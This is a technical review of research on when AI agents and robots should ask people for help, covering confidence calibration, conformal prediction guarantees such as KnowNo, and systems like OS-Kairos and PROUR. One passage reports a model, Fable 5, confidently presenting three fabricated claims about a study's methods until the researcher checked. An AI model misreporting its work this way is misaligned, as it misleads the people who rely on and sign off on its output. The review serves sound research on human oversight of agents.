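OS-Kairos is a phone agent trained to score its own actions. Cheng and colleagues started with an existing agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, and gave it tasks with complications such as missing information, logged-out accounts and pop-ups. GPT-4o rated each proposed action from 1 to 5. If the rating was below 5, the software carried out GPT-4o's action instead, so that the task could continue. The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on these records to produce an action followed by a score. In use, OS-Kairos calls for help when the score is below 4.

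On recorded tasks, OS-Kairos completed 88 percent, against 14 percent for the original agent and 56 percent for a version fine-tuned to act without asking. But there was no person in this test either. Whenever the agent called for help, the software supplied the correct action from the record. A smaller test used 50 instructions on real phones:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original agent alone | 26% |
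| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, with GPT-4o answering calls | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, with a person answering calls | 70% |

The same agent completed more than twice as many tasks when a person helped it as when GPT-4o did, so much of the benefit came from the quality of the help.

Calling on a person for single steps can make a large difference because a task fails if any step fails. If steps are independent, an agent that gets 61 percent of them right will finish a five-step task about 8 percent of the time. At 96 percent per step, it will finish about 82 percent of the time.

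On the recorded tasks, the agent's decision to ask or act matched GPT-4o's ratings on 87 percent of steps. When the researchers used Qwen-VL-Max as the rater instead, the match fell to 58 percent. The score can be only as good as the rater, because if GPT-4o gives a wrong action a 5, the agent learns to be confident in that mistake.

The AITZ results show how many errors such a score can miss. OS-Kairos was given the correct action every time it asked for help, but it still got only 87.5 percent of steps right and completed only 25 percent of tasks. The agent must have got the other 12.5 percent of steps wrong without asking.

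### Training the agent to recognise when to ask

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriOS* that an agent with a confidence threshold stops without explaining why and leaves the user to operate the screen. Their agent learns to recognise when to ask the user a question, and to write the question itself. It asks when information is missing, when several options are reasonable, when an action is sensitive (such as sharing the user's location), or when there is a fault such as a crash or lost connection.

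The researchers collected 622 screenshots, about six in ten of which showed one of these situations. For each example, the agent had to name the situation and write a question. In a separate exercise, it received the question with a person's answer and had to choose the next action. A further round of training rewarded correct diagnoses and actions. The table shows the share of correct actions for the larger of two versions and for the model it started from.

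| Situation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Several options | 10% | 48% |
| Missing information | 14% | 73% |
| Fault | 36% | 84% |
| Sensitive action | 78% | 94% |
| Normal | 61% | 70% |

This design can catch some errors that a confidence threshold would miss, because the agent can learn to ask before sharing a location even when it is sure which button to press. The agent still has to recognise the type of situation. After the first round of training, the smaller version did so correctly on 80 percent of screens and the larger on 75 percent, compared with 47 to 61 percent for existing models. The agent wouldn't ask about a misread number on an ordinary screen, because that belongs to none of the four types.

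*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) also argues that agents should ask follow-up questions instead of only reporting a number, partly because researchers disagree about how to divide uncertainty by its source.

### How well calibrated are current models?

ConfidenceBench tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were about physical situations or arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models stated their confidence as a percentage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored these statements with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and random guesses with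 a stated confidence of 25 percent score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better). One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family and generation. Some of that advantage may come from accuracy rather than calibration, since the Brier score depends on both.

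A model that is well calibrated on one kind of task may not be on another. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence almost matched its accuracy in Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, but it was overconfident on 41 financial research tasks. Sánchez gave it each task three times, with only the relevant documents in the folder. Its average confidence was 98, but its accuracy was 83 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. Among the answers it rated at 90 or above, average confidence was 94.5 and accuracy was 94.8 percent. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, confidence in that group fell slightly to 93.5, while accuracy fell to 88.9 percent.

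In Khaitan and colleagues' test of open conjectures, the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as most of a proof, which helps explain its overconfidence. It gave its highest forecast, 90 percent, to a problem that reduced to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

Designers can rescale overconfident scores using cases with known answers, or use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from such cases to limit errors. Rescaling can't help much when nearly all the scores are about the same, as GPT-5.6-sol's were on the research tasks.

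### What training does to confidence

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it on example replies and on people's preferences between replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this stage. Using token probabilities, they found that accuracy on MMLU rose by about 5 points, but expected calibration error also rose, by about 16 points. Most of the increase in error came from the training and a small part from the chat format. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

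Training for user approval probably contributes to the damage. In a common method, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its scores guide the assistant's training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others, who found that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. But the before-and-after comparison covers the whole stage, so it can't show how much of the damage came from approval training.

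Training a model to reason can also make it overconfident. The standard method rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for a wrong one, so a model is not penalized for being confidently wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more confident during this training, and more overconfident on mathematics.

A different reward can undo some of this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for calibration to the usual one for correctness, and reports better accuracy and calibration on new kinds of task. Such a reward can use the Brier score, which penalizes a wrong answer by 0.90 if the model stated 95 percent confidence, but by only 0.30 if it stated 55 percent. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that earlier methods of this type made models worse at reasoning and still left them overconfident on data unlike their training data. Their own method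 also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, and they report better calibration with little loss of reasoning ability.

Letting a trained model reason for longer seems to help. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but the high setting was no better than standard, at 0.121.

### Confident errors

A threshold misses confident errors without any sign to the user that something has gone wrong, and Sánchez's results make it possible to count them. Suppose a system had called a person whenever the stated confidence was below 90, on the research tasks with irrelevant documents added:

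| Model | Answers with a confidence score | Calls | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 123 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Fable 5 | 118 | 37 | 14 | 9 |

GPT-5.6-sol would have asked the person very few questions, nearly all of them justified, and the person might have concluded that the system was working well. On the same tasks without the irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated every answer at 90 or above, so it would never have called the person, despite making 21 errors.

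Some of these errors were correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected because of their unexpected format. Across all six models, 72 percent of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80, and a provisional regrading reduced that to about 50 percent. Even at the lower figure, a threshold of 80 would have missed about half of the errors.

Sánchez had the same problem while using Fable 5 to help prepare the study. The model presented accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about how the study worked, with no obvious change in tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the files, and the model then wrote that it had fabricated the claims. Because the model's tone did not reveal the errors, Sánchez recommends linking each claim to a source that the person responsible can open and check before signing.

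## Can a rule for asking guarantee a rate of success?

A rule for asking can guarantee a success rate under certain conditions. A method called conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set the cut-off for asking, and it works even when the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that is the best-known system to use this method to decide when to ask a person. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85 percent, and the robot asks for help often enough to reach it.

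### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

In one of the paper's cases, someone in an office kitchen tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

A language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four options for the next step, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave". The software labels them A to D and adds option E, "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to choose the right option and takes the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's score.

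The software drops every option that scores below the cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one is missing. When the right answer is E, the person tells the robot what to do instead.

The multiple-choice format is meant to make the options' scores comparable. A model usually gives a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, so an option could score lower just because it is longer. Scoring the letters A to E avoids this because they are all the same length.

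### Where the cut-off comes from

The designers first collect a number of calibration cases, N, and label the right option in each. They then calculate a nonconformity score for each case, which is 1 minus the score the model gave the right option. It is high when the model thought the right option unlikely. If ε is the error rate the user will accept, the designers sort the nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

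k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If that score is q, the robot keeps every option that the model scores at 1 − q or more.

If there are 19 calibration cases and the user accepts errors in 15 percent of new ones, then k = 20 × 0.85 = 17, and the designers take the 17th smallest nonconformity score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option that the model scores at 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 or higher. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options stay and the robot asks. If the model gave them 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl would stay and the robot would go ahead.

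The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its nonconformity score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all 20 are sorted. In 17 of those places it is at or below the cut-off, so the right option is kept at least 85 percent of the time. Statisticians call this figure the coverage, a word that has a different meaning in selective prediction.

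The argument does not depend on what the model's scores mean. If a model often gives wrong options high scores, the right ones get low scores in the calibration cases. The cut-off then falls, more options stay above it, and the user has to answer more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E and against A and B. KnowNo still reached its 85 percent target for choosing the right plan, but the share of cases in which it called for human help rose from 67 to 86 percent.

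The 85 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected, but they have only one. With 19 cases, about one set in twenty would produce a rule with true coverage below 70 percent. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) demonstrated this problem in rules for predicting robot failures. The rules met the guarantee on average, but many individual rules did not.

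KnowNo deals with this by using 400 calibration cases and a stricter target. The designers have to calibrate for an error rate of about 11 percent to be 99 percent sure that a rule from one set of 400 will miss the right option in at most 15 percent of new cases. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

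### From the right option to a finished task

Coverage only means that the right option is on the list. It leads to task success if the person always picks the right option when it is there and the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses. The robot then fails only when the right option is missing, which happens in at most 15 percent of cases.

As with the phone agents, one wrong step can ruin a task that has several, so keeping the right option 85 percent of the time at each step isn't enough. What the robot does at one step also changes what it faces at the next.

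Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and give it the lowest score that the right option received at any step. If the right options scored 0.90, 0.40 and 0.75, the task's score is 0.40 and its nonconformity score is 0.60. The designers then find the cut-off as before. The robot can apply this cut-off to each step of a new task as it arrives, without seeing the later steps, because the lowest score is above the cut-off exactly when all the scores are.

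The proof holds even though the calibration tasks assume that every earlier action was correct and a real robot may make mistakes. As long as the right option is in the set the robot is considering, the robot acts correctly, alone or with help, and stays in the kind of situation found in the calibration tasks. Once the set leaves out the right option, the robot may end up in an unfamiliar situation, but that task already counts as a failure under the error allowance.

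The drawback is that one difficult step can lower the cut-off for a whole task. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured this with simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. They used a similar method that also allows for routes of different lengths. With a coverage target of 90 percent, calibrating on individual steps gave one agent, DUET, only 85 percent coverage per step. Calibrating on the worst step of each route raised this to 96.5 percent, but it also raised the average number of options left at each step from 2.6 to 6.7, too many to give the agent much guidance about where to go.

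### Results on real robots

In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. In another, a mobile robot did kitchen jobs such as throwing things away or putting a bowl in the microwave. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with an uncalibrated rule, which adds options, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities reach a set total. They adjusted that total so that both rules would choose the right plan equally often.

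| Test and rule | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with help | Tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%): KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting food: uncalibrated rule | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food: no help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen jobs (target 85%): KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen jobs: uncalibrated rule | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen jobs: no help | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

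Calibration reduced the number of questions by 14 per hundred steps in both tests. In the sorting test, the uncalibrated rule, set to a total of 75 percent, asked for help in 87 percent of steps.

Still, the arm did without a person's help in only 8 percent of its 50 trials, and about a quarter of the trials failed anyway. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of questions, so a rule that kept all five options every time would meet any target. So when two conformal systems meet the same target, the useful comparison is how often each has to ask.

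### Asking less without lowering the target

If the model's scores were the true probabilities, KnowNo's rule would leave the fewest options, on average, of any rule with the same coverage. Better scores should therefore mean fewer questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) tries to improve the scores by having the model explain which options are valid before the calibration step.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, took the cut-off into account when training the model. Their training penalises a wrong option for scoring above the cut-off only when the right option does too, so getting the right option above the cut-off takes priority over ruling out wrong ones. They tested a small Google model, Gemma 3 with a billion parameters, on moving objects around a simulated grid. The untrained model needed help at every step. At a target of 95 percent, ordinary fine-tuning reduced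 this to 12.7 percent of steps and the new method to 9.7 percent, both with coverage of 98.7 percent. The robot still needed help at least once in half of its missions, because a mission has many steps.

A low help rate is good only if the robot asks about the right things. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AmbiK* with a thousand pairs of kitchen instructions. One instruction in each pair was clear ("pour it into a ceramic mug") and the other was ambiguous ("pour it into a mug", with several mugs in the kitchen). They ran KnowNo with four older language models, which wrote the options and chose among them. KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous version in only 16 to 40 percent of pairs. KnowNo and two related methods mostly asked for help either always or never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain"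 captured what the user meant better in most comparisons.

When Ivanova and colleagues repeated KnowNo on its original kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5, it succeeded 79 percent of the time and asked for help 80 percent of the time, which they consider consistent with the original results. They suspect those tasks were easier because they were short and uniform, with only a few objects in each scene. A conformal rule can reach its target success rate even if it cannot recognise an ambiguous request, by asking about nearly everything.

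### New cases have to resemble the calibration cases

The argument about ranks requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. If a robot is calibrated in one kitchen and used in another, the new cases may not be exchangeable with the old ones.

Feliren and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration and test data differ. When they divided routes at random into calibration and test sets, coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they calibrated in buildings that the agents knew from training and tested in new ones, whole-route coverage fell below the target in five of six conditions. Coverage of individual steps still met the target, so an engineer who checked only the steps would have missed the shortfall.

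Wang and colleagues got a better result when they moved their robot from a grid of keys, balls and boxes to a smaller one with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and kept the old cut-off. Coverage in 80 missions was 98.1 percent, above the target of 95. That is encouraging for this change of setting, but the proof doesn't cover it. To find out whether a new setting is more like the smaller grid or the unfamiliar buildings, someone has to label cases there, and those cases could then be used for a new calibration.

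Several groups try to calibrate on a wider range of conditions in advance. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), on steering robots with language, calibrates on scenes deliberately altered in ways the models never saw in training. Its proof then assumes that real use resembles those altered scenes. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) calibrates on 100 damaged robots and adds a check for new robots whose test readings are unusually uncertain. Its guarantee doesn't cover robots with damage outside the calibration range, and it doesn't guarantee that the check will catch them. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem for language models in general.

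Another approach, online conformal prediction, keeps adjusting the cut-off as answers come in. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends it to robots that get only occasional feedback from an expert.

A robot can also lose its guarantee by learning. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a system called R2-VLA that stores each correction from its helper and consults it in similar scenes. Every addition to this memory can change both what the robot does and how uncertain it is, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old cut-off. They therefore recalibrate after each update with a fresh set of trial runs. In simulation, success rose and requests for help fell over successive rounds. A company that wants its robots to learn from people's answers would have to budget for this repeated testing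 as well as for the answers.

### The person has to answer correctly

KnowNo's proof and experiments both assume that the person never makes mistakes. In the sorting test, the researchers simulated someone who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts.

Small error rates add up over a task. If sorting three items takes three steps, a help rate of 58 percent means about 1.7 questions per task. If the person answers 5 percent of questions wrong, about 8 percent of tasks would include a wrong answer, and KnowNo's rate of correct plans would fall from 76 to about 70 percent.

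When a task has several steps and more than one option is acceptable, the proof puts a further condition on the person. The calibration follows the acceptable option that the model scored highest at each step, so the person must choose that option too. If someone would be happy with Coke or Sprite and picks Sprite when the model ranked Coke higher, the choice is acceptable but takes the task down a path that the calibration didn't cover. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in order of score and ask the person to take the first acceptable one. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), which extends the method to teams of robots, also assumes that users help faithfully and warns that the guarantee's conditions may change if they don't.

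*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) noted that earlier work had mostly assumed that a short list of possible answers is a good way to put the question, and reported some evidence that people can use such lists effectively. This makes correct answers more likely, but the proof requires every answer to be correct.

Liu and colleagues avoid the assumption by calibrating on the outcomes of complete tasks in which the helper takes part. If the helper gives a bad instruction and the task fails, the failure counts against the cut-off. Their helper was another trained robot policy, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do as helpers. The guarantee also applies only to the helper used in the calibration. A warehouse that calibrates with its most experienced operator would need to calibrate again if it put a trainee on the night shift.

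### The robot has to see and move properly

KnowNo assumes that its text description of the scene is right and that the robot can do whatever it decides to do. In the kitchen tests, the robot chose the right plan in 87 percent of cases but completed only 76 percent of the tasks, nine points below the user's target. Asking more questions about which bowl to use wouldn't have prevented failures in carrying out the plan, such as dropping the bowl.

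*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives a robot a way to signal that it can't do the job. Before moving, the robot draws ten possible movements from its controller and predicts what its camera would see after each. One AI model describes the predicted outcomes in words, and another scores the descriptions against the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then removes the low-scoring options. If only one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several options remain, the robot asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later trains on the correction.

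The distinction saves effort, because answering a question is much easier than steering a robot arm. In a test with cups and two bins, people had to help with 6 percent of the robot's steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10 percent when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16 percent when the robot called for help whenever several versions of its controller disagreed. Many of those disagreements didn't matter, because there is more than one good way to pick up a cup.

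Yuan and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than KnowNo's, however. Under it, the system will choose the right response in at least 85 percent of cases, but a justified request for retraining counts as right even though the cup is still on the table. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of what the movements would do.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee is about how often the robot finishes its tasks. The robot's controller turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, and an added network estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do. The robot asks for help when this estimate is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers run all the calibration tasks with each candidate and count the failures, whatever their cause. A candidate passes if the robot fails so rarely that this result would be very unlikely if the true failure rate were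 above the user's limit. Among the candidates that pass, they choose the one with which the robot asks for help least often.

Suppose the user will accept failure in 20 percent of tasks and the designers run 100 tasks. If they test one threshold for asking and allow a 5 percent risk of wrongly approving it, the system may fail at most 13 tasks. If they test ten thresholds, one may look good by chance, so the system may fail at most nine tasks with each threshold. The method needs many runs, which are easy to do in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

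R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings and missed the other by about one point. One of the three controllers succeeded 62.8 percent of the time on average without help, and 72 percent when it got help at 49 percent of steps. Asking equally often but at random raised success to only 65.5 percent, so most of the gain came from choosing when to ask. But the targets were modest. On the longest tasks, that controller's target was only 40 percent, and it needed help at two-thirds of steps to reach 42.7 percent.

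### The guarantee is an average over cases

A rule can succeed in 85 percent of all cases and still fail in most cases of one kind. Suppose 80 of every 100 instructions are clear and the robot gets all of them right. It can then fail on 15 of the 20 ambiguous ones and still meet its 85 percent target. For a user who tends to give ambiguous instructions, the robot would fail most of the time.

The average also combines the cases in which the robot asks with those it handles alone. In the kitchen test, KnowNo chose a wrong plan in 13 cases out of 100 and acted without help in 33. If all the wrong plans were among those 33, the robot was wrong nearly 40 percent of the time when it didn't ask. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, so someone who sees the robot act without asking can't assume it has an 85 percent chance of being right.

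Yuan and colleagues therefore checked clear, ambiguous and impossible tasks separately. The method worked best when the model first listed what the user might mean and then scored the options for each meaning. For example, a user might ask for a block to be put in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" when all ten possible movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that scores the options directly strongly favours that hole, while one that first lists the possibility that the user is left-handed gives some weight to "none of the above". Listing the meanings first generally kept coverage at or above the 85 percent target, without the constant questions that some other scoring methods produced.

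A designer can also build the separation into the guarantee. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* uses "class-conditional" conformal prediction, which controls the error rate within one class of cases, to limit how often the system changes a robot's instructions when the change wouldn't help. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) trains a small network to adjust the nonconformity score to the situation. But when Feliren and colleagues tried a learned adjustment of their own, it left more options on all four of their agents and improved coverage on only two.

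Separate guarantees also need enough cases of each kind, and these are hardest to collect where mistakes are most serious. KnowNo's average counts a metal bowl in the microwave as one failure, the same as a can in the wrong drawer. A designer might want an error rate of 1 percent for anything that could start a fire. With 19 such cases, the cutoff would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. The rule can't drop any option until there are at least 99 cases. Until someone collects them, the robot effectively has an approval gate for that kind of action.

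## Which questions should go to a person, and which can be looked up?

Low confidence alone is a poor reason to ask a person, because the missing fact may be in a file and the person may not know it. Suppose the assistant can't tell which of two Sams the manager means, and is 50 percent confident in each. The manager can answer that at once. If the assistant is instead sure that the manager means Sam Patel but finds two addresses for Patel, one from an old job in another department, it may also be 50 percent confident in each address. In that case, the staff directory is a better source than the manager.

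Agents often ask users unnecessary questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate computers for simulated users. Of the 609 questions it reports from all the models tested, only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 percent were about one the user had already stated and 23 percent were unrelated to any requirement.

In customer service, most of the missing information seems to be in the company's records. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and can read and change the company's records. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label the steps at which there was something to find out or check, then corrected the labels by hand. Of 19,022 such steps, 89.1 percent concerned facts about the world, such as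 a reservation number, a refund total or the airline's rules, and the rest concerned what the customer wanted. The first share is probably smaller in work where fewer of the relevant facts are in a database, such as planning someone's holiday.

### How PROUR chooses between asking and checking

Li and colleagues built a system called PROUR ("proactive uncertainty routing"), which decides at each step whether to act, ask the user or check the world. A language model reads the conversation and writes five independent guesses at what the user is trying to do. For each guess, the model then proposes four next actions, each consisting of a tool and its inputs. The software pools the proposals, removes duplicates and calculates the probability the model assigns to each action under each guess.

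If different readings lead to different actions, the system needs to know what the user meant. If the action is still unclear once the reading is fixed, the system needs a fact about the world. PROUR measures both with entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), which is 0 bits when one action is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. If p₁ to p₅ are the action probabilities under the five readings and p̄ is their average, then

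H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ)

The part in brackets measures how much the readings disagree, and it is zero when every reading gives the same probabilities. The last part is the uncertainty that remains within a reading.

Suppose the manager's request has two equally common readings, one that means sending the report to Patel and one that means sending it to Lindgren. Each reading leads to only one action, so the entropy within each is 0. Averaged over the readings, each action has a probability of one half, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit. All of the uncertainty is therefore disagreement between readings, and the assistant should ask the manager. If every reading instead means Patel, but Patel's two addresses are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit both within each reading and for the average. The disagreement is then 0, and the assistant should check the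 directory. A plain confidence score would be 50 percent in both cases.

Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together. If one reading leads to Patel's two addresses and the other to Lindgren's only address, the total uncertainty is 1.5 bits, with 1 bit from disagreement between the readings and half a bit from uncertainty within a reading. PROUR asks the user first in such cases because the answer may make the search unnecessary. If the manager says Lindgren, nobody needs Patel's address. Searching first has another drawback. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models given retrieved documents are less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

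If the disagreement is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user. Otherwise, if the uncertainty within readings is above 0.20, a separate model looks for the answer, using tools that can read records but not change them. That model has to cite the record, calculation or rule behind its answer, or reply that it has insufficient evidence. If neither score is over its threshold, PROUR acts.

Li and colleagues call the two parts "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. The standard formula that Kirchhof and colleagues quote uses these names the other way round, which can be confusing. That formula compares different versions of a model instead of different readings of a goal. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments on image classifiers in which the two parts rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. If the same happened in PROUR, the split would be nearly useless for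 deciding where to look, but it does seem to carry some information. On 240 labelled steps from airline tasks, PROUR's choices had an average F1 of 0.74 across the three options, compared with 0.54 when the same model was simply prompted to choose one.

### PROUR's results

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and an even smaller model wrote the questions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

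| Method | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.80 | 18.00 | 17.40 | 28.90 |
| Ask-before-Plan, the best earlier method | 23.19 | 24.00 | 23.60 | 23.50 |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 24.30 | 26.00 | 25.15 | 23.20 |
| PROUR, checking the world only | 15.70 | 30.00 | 22.85 | 30.70 |
| PROUR | 27.00 | 29.33 | 28.17 | 21.33 |

PROUR averaged 28.17 percent, 4.57 points above the best earlier method, and took fewer steps. The benefit of having both sources came from the retail tasks, where checking alone did worse than the unaided agent. On the airline tasks, checking alone did better than PROUR, but by less than one task.

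The wording of the questions mattered at least as much as where PROUR sent them. When the small model that wrote the questions had no special training, average success was 22.51 percent, lower than with Ask-before-Plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, reached 28.80 percent in the same role, also without special training. PROUR also helped a stronger agent, raising success from 37.12 to 48.20 percent when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the agent.

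PROUR makes 30 model calls for each decision and took nearly 12 minutes per task on average. When Li and colleagues limited it to 16 decisions per task, the time fell to a little over nine minutes and the success rate rose slightly, to 29.42 percent. They suspect that later questions and checks mostly add clutter.

Like other methods that rely on repeated samples, PROUR misses mistakes that all the samples share. It can also check needlessly when two actions are equally likely because both would work. For example, an agent that could look up either the order or the customer first doesn't need more information to choose between them.

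### A cheaper way to separate the two

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) makes a similar distinction with one prompt and one model call per step. The agent first rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means the request is fully specified, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then proposes an action and states its confidence in it. If the first rating is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask the user. Unlike PROUR, this method works with commercial models that don't expose token probabilities. But low confidence in the action doesn't trigger a search, so the method only decides whether to ask the user.

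Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, with 100 tasks for each combination of model and method. Half the tasks had details removed, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these, it received the full instruction. F1 here combines the share of the agent's requests that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks in which it asked. The figures are averages across the five models, and the last row is calculated for an agent that always asks.

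| Method | F1, household | F1, shopping |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On household tasks, separate scores raised F1 by 73 percent over the first method and 36 percent over the second, but always asking would have scored about as well. Accuracy is more informative because it also counts staying silent as correct when the request is complete. Separate scores led to the right decision in 68 percent of household tasks, against 50 percent for always asking. In shopping, they did so only 49 percent of the time, and GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests.

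The extra rating may also distract the agent from its task. Across all benchmarks and models, average task success was 28.6 percent with one confidence score and 27.0 percent with separate scores. Matsnev found cases in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do. But the effect varied widely. On household tasks, success rose from 36 to 46 percent for GPT-5.1 and fell from 54 to 23 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2.

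The ratings are also sensitive to the threshold. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48 percent to 4 percent.

### Choosing a question by information gain

Once a system has decided to ask, it needs a question that will settle as much as possible. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the user's possible goals before the question, minus the average entropy after the answer:

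gain = H(goal) − average of H(goal, given the answer)

Suppose the manager may want to send either the full report or a summary, to either Sam Patel or Sam Lindgren. If the four combinations are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. Asking "Which Sam?" gains 1 bit, because either answer leaves two combinations. Asking "Do you want the full report to go to Patel?" gains only about 0.81 bits on average. A yes identifies the right combination, but there is a three-in-four chance of a no, which leaves three combinations. Asking "Shall I go ahead?" gains nothing, because the answer doesn't rule out any of the four.

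Unlike the expected value of information, this measure doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the system does. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, adds a test for this. It writes programs based on two plausible answers to a question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently.

Nobody can list every goal a real customer might have, so Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a substitute during training, when the true goal is known. They calculate how probable a model finds the text of the true goal before and after a question and its answer. If the text has L tokens, the reward is

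R = (1/L) × [log P(true goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − log P(true goal, given the conversation)]

In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. Before any question is asked, the average log probability of the goal is −3.26 per token. One candidate question asks the customer to confirm the grey sneakers, which they have already requested, and the average falls to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Another asks how the customer wants to pay. The answer includes the gift card's number, and the average rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, so the typical probability per token nearly doubles.

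Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a small model that runs after each of the agent's tool calls and either writes a question or outputs nothing. At each training point, it generates eight candidates, a simulated user answers them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Outputting nothing scores 0, which is higher than the score for a pointless request for confirmation.

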